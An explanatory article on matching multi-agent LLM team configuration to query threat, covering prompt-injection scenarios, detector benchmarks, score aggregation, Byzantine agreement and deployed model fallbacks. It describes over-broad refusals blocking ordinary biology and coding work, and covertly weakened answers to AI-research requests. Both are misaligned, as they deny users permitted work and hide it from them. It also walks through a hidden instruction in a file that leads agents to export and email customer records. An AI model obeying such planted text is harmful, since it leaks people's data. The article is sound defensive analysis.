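# Matching the configuration of a multi-agent LLM system to the threat level of each query

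## What it means to match the team of agents to the threat

In a multi-agent LLM system, several agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), share the work of answering a request. Some systems use the same agents for every request. Others choose the agents for each request, usually to get better answers or save money. A 2026 proposal would also base that choice on how dangerous the request looks, using a broad team for ordinary requests and a small team of trusted agents for requests that may be part of an attack.

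### Agents and how they connect

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM agent as a model plus the software around it, which includes tools to call, some form of memory, and code that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. An agent for expense claims might read a receipt, look up a budget code, write an entry in the ledger, then read the confirmation and pick its next step. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in that one can send email, and for security that difference may matter more than the choice of model.

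Many systems put one agent, the orchestrator, in charge. It splits the request into pieces, hands each piece to a specialist and assembles the results. The specialists exchange messages only with the orchestrator, so this arrangement is usually called a star. In a chain, the agents work in a fixed order and each receives the output of the one before. In a mesh, agents message each other directly and none has overall control. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses the three terms this way, but the meaning of "mesh" varies. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of how bias spreads among five agents, each agent in a mesh sees the responses of only three of the others, and a network in which every agent sees all the others' responses is called "fully connected". Any claim that meshes are safe or unsafe depends on which kind the researchers tested.

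*MESA* (2026) points out that a topology specifies which agents may exchange messages, but the messages that shape the final answer depend on the task and on how the system routes it. A link in these diagrams may therefore carry nothing important for one query and the decisive instruction for the next.

The configuration of a system, then, covers which agents take part, how they communicate, and what tools and memory each one has.

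### Choosing a configuration query by query

An operator can use one fixed configuration for every query. The usual complaint is that this is wasteful, because a system designed for multi-step research may run web searches and rounds of checking to do a sum. But there are many alternatives to choose from. In *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) count 8,640 possible configurations for a modest system of three agents, not including differences in prompt wording.

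Their system, ARC, hands the choice to a small neural network. It first converts the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds some simple features such as length and whether the query seems to need tools. From these the network picks a workflow, the tools to switch on, and a budget for how much text each agent may produce. A second small network then assembles the agents' instructions. The language models themselves stay as they were. The quantity to maximise, for a query *q* and a configuration *c*, is

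U(q, c) = 1[the answer is correct] − λ · cost(c)

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how heavily computation counts against it. On a test of airline customer service, ARC doubled the success rate from 9% to 18%.

Choosing a configuration for each query can be fast. *Codebook Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores 16 communication patterns distilled from successful runs, and its selector produces one for a new query in 2.4 milliseconds.

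That formula has terms for correctness and expense but none for attacks, so a configuration that leaks a customer database still scores well as long as its answer is correct. ARC is typical of the field, which *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes as mainly pursuing task performance and efficiency. A threat-adaptive policy could use the same method, but also take an estimate of the threat as input and aim to avoid harm.

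### What can go wrong

Most attacks on these systems exploit the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its data as text through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) compares this weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a form as though it were a command.

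The attacks can be sorted by who is attacking. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get past the restrictions on what the model will produce, for instance by having it play a character without rules. In a direct prompt injection, the user supplies instructions that override those of the application's designer. The two overlap, since a jailbreak can work by overriding the designer's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instructions in something the system will read, such as a web page or an attachment, and the user is often the victim.

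Unsafe tool use means that an agent uses its legitimate powers to do harm, such as by deleting, paying or sending something it should not. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) stresses that an attacker who controls the model's decisions can do this without finding any flaw in the tool's code. Data leakage means that private information gets out through a tool or through the answer. NIST gives the example of a system that should summarise database rows in general terms but recites them when a user asks.

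Error propagation can occur without an attacker, when one agent makes a mistake and the next takes it as a premise. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K, and a purchasing agent then places rush orders for the materials to make 105,000 units.

Practitioners worry most about prompt injection, which heads the 2026 list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency" (roughly, giving a system more power than its task requires) come next. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full ranking. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few actual incidents involve prompt injection. Such attacks may be rare, or many may go unnoticed.

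### The proposal, and two queries

*SGTO-MAS* (Jamshidi, 2026) gives each query a threat score. It allows broad participation on low-risk queries, but on high-risk ones it favours a conservative subset of agents with high trust scores, which are running estimates of how reliable and safe each agent has been. The reasoning is that every extra agent adds cost and another place for an attack to take hold, while too few agents make the answer fragile. Hagag and colleagues provide some independent support for the worry about large teams, having found multi-agent set-ups more vulnerable than a single agent in most of the configurations they tried.

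An office assistant might have a pool of eight agents: an orchestrator, two document readers, a web searcher, a database agent with access to customer records, a mail agent, a writer and a checker.

An employee asks for a one-page summary of a public report on freight prices. The report comes from a national statistics office and the threat looks low, so the policy admits most of the agents in the pool. Both readers summarise the report independently, the searcher finds last year's edition for comparison, the writer merges the drafts and the checker compares the figures with the source. The database agent might also identify which customers the price changes affect. The operator is assuming that nobody has tampered with the report, and this would be a bad team to give it to if somebody had.

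The same employee then forwards a file from an unfamiliar supplier with the words "please deal with this". The file may contain an instruction, in white type on a white page, to export the customer table and send it to an outside address. The employee doesn't know whether it does, and the software that picks the team can't determine this either, because no agent has read the file yet.

With the broad team, a reader agent passes the contents, including the planted line, to the orchestrator. The orchestrator splits the line into two tasks, telling the database agent to "export the customer table" and the mail agent to "send this file to the following address". Each task looks like ordinary office work. Hagag and colleagues describe how agents that carry out steps tend to work from narrow instructions, without seeing the whole task or its consequences, so the information that would justify a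 refusal never reaches them.

The conservative team has one reader and one checker, and neither can reach the database or send mail. The planted line may fool the reader as easily as before, but the worst result is now a strange summary, which the employee reads and, with luck, finds suspicious. But if the file was an innocent change-of-address form, choosing this team was a false alarm, and the employee has to update the supplier's record by hand because the assistant cannot. People will soon switch off a policy that produces many false alarms.

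The customer records were protected here because two tools were absent. The size of the team had little to do with it, since a team of only the database agent and the mail agent is small and is exactly the one the attacker would pick. High trust scores might not have helped either, if the agents had earned them on clean documents. "Small", "trusted" and "less exposed" are therefore separate properties, though the proposal bundles them together. Exposure here means how much a given set of agents offers for the threats in a query to act on. Current security advice focuses on exposure. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announcement of the 2026 list, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be tricked, and putting enforceable limits on what it can access and do.

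### Threat level and task risk

"High-risk query" can refer to threat level, which is whether someone is attacking, or to task risk, which is how much damage a mistake would do even without an attack. Reid and colleagues follow standard risk management in treating a risk as a way of failing, together with its probability and the severity of its consequences. In those terms, threat level is mostly about the probability of failures caused by an attacker, while task risk is mostly about severity.

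The two often rise together, as they do with the supplier's file. The hard case is a harmless request for an action that nobody can undo. Suppose the records manager asks the assistant to delete 40,000 customer files from before 2019, as the firm's retention rules require. The request is genuine and involves no outside document, so an accurate threat estimator should give it a low score, and a policy based only on threat will then choose the broad team. If one agent reads "before 2019" as "after 2019" and the next accepts that without checking, the firm loses its live records.

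The small team has fewer handoffs in which the date could go wrong, but it may also lack a second agent that would have caught the mistake. The deletion seems to need more checking: a trial run that lists the files, an agent that compares the list with the original request, and a person who approves it. High task risk may therefore call for more agents, whereas high threat calls for fewer, and a designer who adds the two into one number can't tell from it whether to add or remove agents.

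Conversely, someone who tries to jailbreak a chatbot with no tools into writing a rude limerick is certainly attacking, but almost nothing is at stake.

Jamshidi's own score blurs this distinction. It is a weighted sum of four estimates, for prompt injection, unsafe tool use, data leakage and "hallucination propagation", which is the spread of a model's confident fabrications from agent to agent. Hallucination propagation doesn't require an attacker, so an innocent but difficult question could raise the "threat" score. None of the four components measures how much damage an honest mistake would do.

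### Two meanings of "exploratory"

A second ambiguity is in the word "exploration". When Jamshidi asks whether low-risk queries permit "broader performance-oriented exploration", the natural reading is that more agents, or more varied ones, work on the query. The phrase could also refer to how the program searches for a team. The program keeps 20 candidate teams and revises them over up to 30 rounds, sometimes moving a candidate towards a randomly chosen one (exploration) and sometimes towards the best found so far (exploitation). A broader search of this kind doesn't necessarily produce a larger team, and could select only four of the twenty agents.

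The breadth of the search and the breadth of the selected team can even move in opposite directions. One of Jamshidi's formulas sets the size of the search's random steps to r₀(1 + Ω), where r₀ is the normal size and Ω is the threat score between 0 and 1. Taken literally, the formula gives a more threatening query a wider search for a narrower team, although the accompanying text describes the search under high risk as more conservative. Jamshidi measures the two separately, with one figure for the spread among candidate teams during the search and another for the variety among the agents finally selected. Evidence about the search doesn't show whether the working team became more cautious.

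### A precedent in access control

Computer security has faced a similar problem. Traditional access control checks fixed attributes, such as whether a person has the right clearance for a document. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* (McGraw, 2009) presents an alternative from the US National Security Agency in which the rules tighten or loosen with the current estimated risk. The system estimates the risk from the people, the machines and their surroundings, and compares it with the level that policy allows. If the risk is too high, the system checks whether policy lets operational need outweigh it. For example, troops under fire may have to get a piece of information even though it could leak. A rule that maps threat directly to a smaller team has no step for weighing need against risk, so it can't account for a user who urgently needs what the larger team can do.

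### What a designer has to decide

The order matters, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. How threatening is this query, and what can the estimate draw on before any agent has opened the attachment?
2. Which of the available configurations are in fact safer, and against which attacks? Counting agents will not settle this.
3. At what score should the system switch to a more conservative configuration, given what a missed attack costs and what a false alarm costs?
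4. What should happen when the threat is low but the task risk is high, as with the bulk deletion?
5. When should the system revise its choice, if a document that arrives halfway through changes the picture or if users learn which wordings get them the bigger team?
6. How can anyone tell that the matching helped? A policy that simply used small teams more often might block just as many attacks without estimating anything.

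## Estimating how threatening a query is

The system has to estimate the threat before it picks a team of agents, so it can't use anything those agents would find out. When the employee forwards the supplier's file, the system can base its estimate on the four-word instruction, the file, some of the account's history, and a guess at which tools the job will need.

### What the estimate can draw on

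The query text may be enough to detect a jailbreak or a direct injection, since it contains the attack. It is nearly useless for detecting an indirect injection, because a user could write "please deal with this" whether the attachment is an ordinary address form or contains injected instructions.

A scanner therefore has to read the attachment before the agents do. It can do this fairly safely if it only outputs a number. The planted line may cause it to give a low score, but it has no mail tool, so it can't send the customer table anywhere. Anthropic already screens input to its Claude Fable models this way. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the automatic checks cover memory, files, connected services and web search results as well as the latest message, so text the user never typed can set them off.

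When the system picks the team, it can scan only the user's input and the files already attached. This scan misses threats that arrive mid-task, such as a hostile web page or a message from a compromised team member, so the system needs a later check to catch them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the danger from compromised team members as new to multi-agent systems.

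Account history helps estimate whether a user is hostile. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page invites security professionals to verify their identity so that they can keep using a model for work that looks risky, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one way to reduce false alarms. But an employee with a clean record can unknowingly forward a file that contains malicious instructions. A good record should therefore lower the estimated threat of a jailbreak, but not of indirect injection.

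The tools a request needs affect how much harm an attack could do. A planted instruction could do much more with access to both the customer database and outgoing mail than it could in a request for a summary. Like task risk, this concerns the severity of an attack, so it belongs outside the threat score. The tools needed also have to be guessed, since a request like "please deal with this" doesn't show whether the job needs the mail agent.

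### Rules, classifiers and judges

A rule is a fixed test written by a programmer, such as whether the sender is missing from the address book, whether the page has white text on a white background, or whether the message contains "ignore previous instructions". Rules are quick, and anyone can see why one fired. They work well for facts that a program can check but badly for meaning, because an attacker can keep rewording a sentence.

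A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples that returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. Guard models flag harmful requests in general, while injection detectors flag planted instructions. An operator can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge. This costs more per check, but the judge can compare the suspicious text with what the user asked for.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 injection detectors and two judges on the kind of text that agents read, such as calendar entries and transaction lists. The text came from two collections of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. To get outputs that were certainly harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without an attack. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls, and labelled any output that changed as hostile. A third collection, BIPIA, contains emails,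 tables and programming answers with attacks inserted.

A detector flags a text when its score crosses a threshold. The false alarm figures below use each detector's default threshold. For the figures on attacks caught, Liu set the threshold separately on each collection so that 1% of harmless texts would cause a false alarm.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
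|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard catches 95% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2% of those in AgentDojo, so a detector's results on one benchmark can be misleading. It also gives a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's reply "Password updated", which means its scores aren't probabilities of an attack.

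The training data seems to explain this. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs and 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but those 53 appeared as short prompts rather than inside a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on the wording gave it no advantage. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on agent-style inputs but none of these attacks, did best on both agent collections.

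A detector's false alarms are easier to predict than its missed attacks. Detectors that flag too much on AgentDojo tend to do so on τ-bench as well, but their ranking by attacks caught barely carries over. An operator can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate quite well by running it on the system's own harmless logs, but will know much less about what it misses. Liu's catch rates are also optimistic, because the attacks were fixed in advance and not tailored to the detector.

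The judges did respectably without special training, but they were poor at detecting one kind of attack. Liu asked them about unwanted actions, and the judge built on Qwen2.5-7B caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that try to change how the assistant answers the user's own question (for example, by making it reply in code). The judges might have caught more with a different question, but it is unknown how many false alarms that would have added.

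Small changes in how text is presented to a detector can matter as much as the choice of detector. One detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the kind of text it receives. When Liu changed the label on harmless τ-bench outputs from "other" to "tool result", the share that Sheltron flagged fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

*LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long documents. On paper reviews and résumés, two flagged every harmless document and another two missed every attack. Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms in Liu's test, but in *LongPIBench* it flagged between 41% and 95% of harmless documents, depending on the task. The two studies may have split long inputs differently, but a supplier's contract is much more like the documents in *LongPIBench* than like a short text such as "Password updated".

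A typical mistake of guard models is to flag harmless prompts because of their vocabulary. The NotInject test set consists of harmless prompts containing words that often occur in injections. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%, and Llama Guard 4's from zero to 2.65%. The samples are small (3.54% is four prompts), and *PIDS-Bench* (2026) repeats a warning from NotInject's creators that seeded trigger words may understate the problem on realistic prompts. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a full set of defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as documentation of system commands.

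Running several detectors and accepting a flag from any of them catches more attacks, but *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that the combined false-alarm rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because different detectors wrongly flag different harmless texts.

### From four risks to one number

The four estimates behind Jamshidi's threat score form a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers, each between 0 and 1:

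R = (prompt injection, hallucination propagation, unsafe tool use, data leakage)

Their weighted sum is the threat score Ω:

Ω = ω₁φ₁ + ω₂φ₂ + ω₃φ₃ + ω₄φ₄, with ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃ + ω₄ = 1

where each φ is one of the four estimates and each ω is the importance the designer gives it. In the published test, the estimates came from the category already assigned to each query, so no detector had to produce them.

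Suppose all four weights are 0.25. A query that is certainly a prompt injection and carries no other risk has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) and scores 0.25. A query mildly suspected of all four risks has the vector (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and also scores 0.25. A policy that uses only the total must treat the two queries alike. If it switches to the conservative team at 0.5, it sends both to the broad team.

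Changing the weights doesn't really fix this. They add up to 1, so a risk that is certain can never score more than its own weight when no other risk is present. If a designer raises the weight on injection to 0.7, the other three risks share the remaining 0.3, and a certain data leak on its own scores at most 0.3.

Taking the largest of the four numbers gives 1 for the definite injection and 0.25 for the vague suspicion, which seems much closer to what a security team would want. Another method is to treat the numbers as if they were probabilities of independent events and calculate the chance that at least one happens, which is 1 for the injection and 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68, for the vague suspicion. With both methods, a false alarm from any one component can raise the combined score. If four independent estimators each wrongly report a high risk on 5% of harmless queries, about 19% of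 harmless queries will have at least one high number. A weighted sum reduces the effect of these errors, but it also reduces the effect of a real attack that raises only one number.

A single score also omits information needed to choose a remedy. If the danger is a data leak, the obvious remedy is to leave out the database agent, whereas an extra checker may help with hallucination. Jamshidi's method keeps the four numbers to estimate each agent's exposure, but it uses their total to choose between broad and conservative participation.

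### When attacks are rare

Suppose a system gets 10,000 queries and 1% of them are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile queries (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, which is 15%. On a test set of 5,000 hostile and 5,000 harmless queries, the same detector would flag 4,500 of the hostile queries and 250 of the harmless ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but when attacks are rare, harmless queries far outnumber hostile ones, so a larger share of its flags are false.

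If only one query in a thousand is hostile, fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. Nobody knows the actual share of hostile queries for most systems, but the scarcity of reported prompt-injection incidents suggests that it could be low.

A flag that is right 15% of the time is still informative. It raises the chance that a query is hostile from 1% to 15%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%. A flag may justify giving the query to a more careful team, but not accusing the user of anything or refusing outright. This is an argument for changing the configuration, because it lets the system respond to weak evidence with something milder than a refusal.

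Improving recall barely reduces the share of flags that are false. If a detector caught every attack but kept the 5% false-alarm rate, 17% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1%, with recall still at 90%, raises the correct share to 48%. Liu measures detectors at a 1% false-alarm rate for this reason.

False alarms are more likely in tasks with several inputs. In Liu's AgentDojo data, a task produced 3.5 tool outputs on average. If each harmless output has an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, about 16% of harmless tasks will have at least one.

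A second check can remove many of the false alarms with little extra computation. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes this setup in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on every request, and a second model examines only the requests the probe flags. If, for illustration, the second check kept 95% of the hostile queries and 10% of the harmless ones among the 585 flagged above, about 86 hostile and 50 harmless queries would remain, and 63% of the final flags would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. The improvement will be smaller if, for example, documentation full of commands confuses both.

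### How much the past should count

Jamshidi also smooths the threat estimate over time:

new estimate = χ × previous estimate + (1 − χ) × current reading

where χ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the past. The stated aim is to make the system less sensitive to brief fluctuations and noisy readings. The trouble is that an attack may itself be a brief fluctuation.

If χ = 0.8 and a query with a threat of 0.9 follows a long run of ordinary queries at 0.1, the smoothed estimate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, which most policies would treat as low. If the attacker keeps sending queries at 0.9, the estimate rises to 0.39, then 0.49, then 0.57. A policy that switches at 0.5 therefore assigns the broad team to the first three hostile queries, and one query is enough in the case of the supplier's file.

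Smoothing suits repeated measurements of something that changes slowly. That may describe a user's intentions over a conversation, but it doesn't describe a series of unrelated attachments. Averaging across all users creates another problem, because harmless queries from a hundred users will lower the threat estimate for one attacker.

One remedy is to let the score rise at once but fall slowly. The system uses the current reading or the smoothed value, whichever is higher. In the same example, the score jumps to 0.9 on the hostile query, then falls through 0.74, 0.61 and 0.51 to 0.43 as ordinary queries follow. The conservative team handles the attack and the next three queries, which is useful if the attacker is trying variations.

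Remembering earlier readings also makes false alarms last longer. If 5% of harmless queries wrongly get a reading of 0.9, and each false alarm also restricts the next three queries, then nearly 19% of harmless queries go to the conservative team. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable when each reading affects only one query may therefore be too high when readings carry over.

Some deployed systems extend restrictions beyond the request that triggered them. When a check on a Fable model sends a request to a weaker model, Anthropic keeps the conversation on the weaker model unless the user switches back. Even after the user switches back, the original request may trigger the check again because it is still in the conversation. OpenAI has applied restrictions to whole accounts. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's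 requests until the user gets verified or the restriction lapses. OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases, since not every affected user would want to go through verification.

### Claude Fable 5: changing the model instead of the team

The closest policy to a threat-adaptive one in wide use changes which model answers but doesn't address teams of agents. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as its most capable generally available model. Classifiers screened for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

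The danger here is mostly a hostile user who wants to use the model's skill, so switching to a less skilled model makes sense. That would be a poor defense against the supplier's file, because a weaker model isn't necessarily harder to trick and would still have the mail tool.

Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions. This figure includes justified fallbacks, so a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief was wrong to treat it as a false-alarm rate. But if attackers are rare, the two rates can't differ much. For example, if 5% of sessions had a fallback and 1% were hostile, at least 4% of the harmless sessions had a fallback.

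The average hid large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects measurements from independent testers. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, and the organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, reported about 35%. Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The "less than 5%" figure was close to meaningless for a biologist. A reporter for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" the day after launch and got an answer from the weaker model.

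Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is meant to ensure that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material.

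The same post gives an example of the trade-off. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After the US government learned of this and imposed export controls, Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

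The angriest dispute was about a restriction on requests about developing frontier language models, which Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the restriction "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised within about a day of the launch and made these fallbacks visible too.

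In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic justified the secrecy by saying that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, whereas invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. That is probably true, but a user who doesn't know about a downgrade can't correct for it or report it as a mistake, and everyone else has to wonder whether any poor answer was deliberate. An office assistant that drops its database agent without telling the user would raise the same doubt.

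Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology check in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, to avoid delaying it for everyone else. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail. It also consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now receives most questions about symptoms and lab results, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally fires on dangerous requests, but the 85% figure does not measure this.

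Cybersecurity has been slower to improve. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and said its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

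The current Fable models have a separate detector and response for each kind of threat, which would not be possible if they combined the risks into a single weighted score. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, offensive cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8, and the system blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning, with no fallback.

OpenAI's version is narrower. Automated monitors look for suspicious cybersecurity activity in GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI sends the risky traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. The company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and warned that the monitors might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Without figures for how much traffic is rerouted and how much legitimate work is flagged, we can't tell whether OpenAI's detectors are more accurate than Anthropic's or set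 to flag less often.

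## Finding out which configurations are safer

The proposal treats a small team as the safer choice for a threatening query. Whether it is safer depends first on how many agents an attacker has to fool.

### Counting the agents an attacker must fool

Suppose an attack fools each agent with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If one fooled agent is enough to cause harm, a team of *n* agents is safe only when all of them resist, so the probability of harm is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 10% for one agent, 34% for four and 88% for twenty.

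Now suppose an attacker must fool a majority of the agents to cause harm, as when a payment goes out only if most of them vote for it. In a team of three, the attacker has to fool at least two, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With five agents, the probability is 0.9%. Under this rule, a single agent is the most dangerous configuration, at 10%.

Both kinds of harm are possible in the office assistant. Any agent with the mail tool can send something it shouldn't, whereas a wrong figure in a summary may go uncorrected only if two readers and a checker all miss it. For the first kind, *n* should count only the agents that can do the harm, so a checker without tools doesn't add to the risk of a leak.

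Stealing the customer table takes both the database agent and the mail agent, but both follow the orchestrator's instructions, so an attacker only has to fool the orchestrator. If the attacker has a 10% chance of fooling any one agent, the risk is 10%. It would be 1% (0.1 × 0.1) if the attacker had to fool the database and mail agents independently.

### Agents that fail together

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that each agent is fooled independently. Agents that run on the same model have the same weaknesses, so a wording that fools one will probably fool the others. If an attack always fools either every agent or none, the risk is 10% for every team size under both rules.

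The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of attacks fool every agent, and the rest fool agents independently, just often enough that each agent is still fooled by 10% of attacks overall.

| Agents | One is enough, independent | One is enough, partly shared | Majority needed, independent | Majority needed, partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
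| 5 | 41% | 28% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% | under 0.001% | 5.0% |

Sharing makes large teams less dangerous when one fooled agent is enough for an attack to succeed, but it removes most of the benefit of voting. No number of voters can bring the risk below 5%.

Language models do make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is larger between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. Errors also overlap across developers, which limits the benefit of mixing them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Models can agree without communicating, as they did in *Unanimously Bullish*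 (2026), a study of trading signals.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several of its 15 models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Those mistakes were not caused by an attack, and failures under attack could overlap less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a benchmark's planted instructions succeeded 36.1% of the time against teams running GPT-4.1 and never against teams running GPT-5.5. A team that mixed the two models would fail less uniformly than a team of GPT-4.1 agents, but an operator who knew these numbers would use GPT-5.5 for every agent.

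### Reaching agreement when some agents lie

The majority calculation also assumes that a trustworthy program counts the votes. If the agents have to agree by messaging each other, the team must be larger. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that tolerating *f* participants who may behave arbitrarily takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes the participants as generals, some of them traitors, who communicate by messenger. Three generals cannot tolerate even one traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports being told "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the other is lying or the commander sent two different orders, because the messages he receives are the same in both cases. With a fourth general, each loyal lieutenant can compare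 three reports and follow the majority.

Five agents can therefore tolerate two traitors if a trusted program counts their votes. If the agents must agree among themselves, five can tolerate only one traitor, and tolerating two would take seven agents. This bound assumes that messages arrive unaltered and that the receiver knows who sent them. It no longer applies if agents can sign messages with unforgeable signatures. The bound also covers only agreement, so loyal agents that all misread the supplier's file in the same way can still agree on a wrong answer.

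*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to language models, because the models' outputs vary from run to run, their reasoning is opaque, and the number of compromised agents can grow during a task. Yet *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that some teams kept their consensus on school maths problems when six of their seven members were malicious, far beyond the classical limit. This result is consistent with the theorem, which covers what a protocol can guarantee against worst-case behaviour by malicious members. An agent that can redo a sum can catch a false answer, which the generals in the classical problem had no way to do, but a reader agent usually can't check a supplier's new bank details by working them out itself.

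How a team weighs its members' answers can matter much more than its size. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) built teams of seven agents: four strong, two weak, and one that gave false answers and always reported complete confidence in them. With a method that relies on each agent's stated confidence, the agents' average accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3% when all the agents could message each other. When each agent instead scored the others' answers and discarded the worst, accuracy stayed at 69.5%. The test had only 30 questions, but a 55-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

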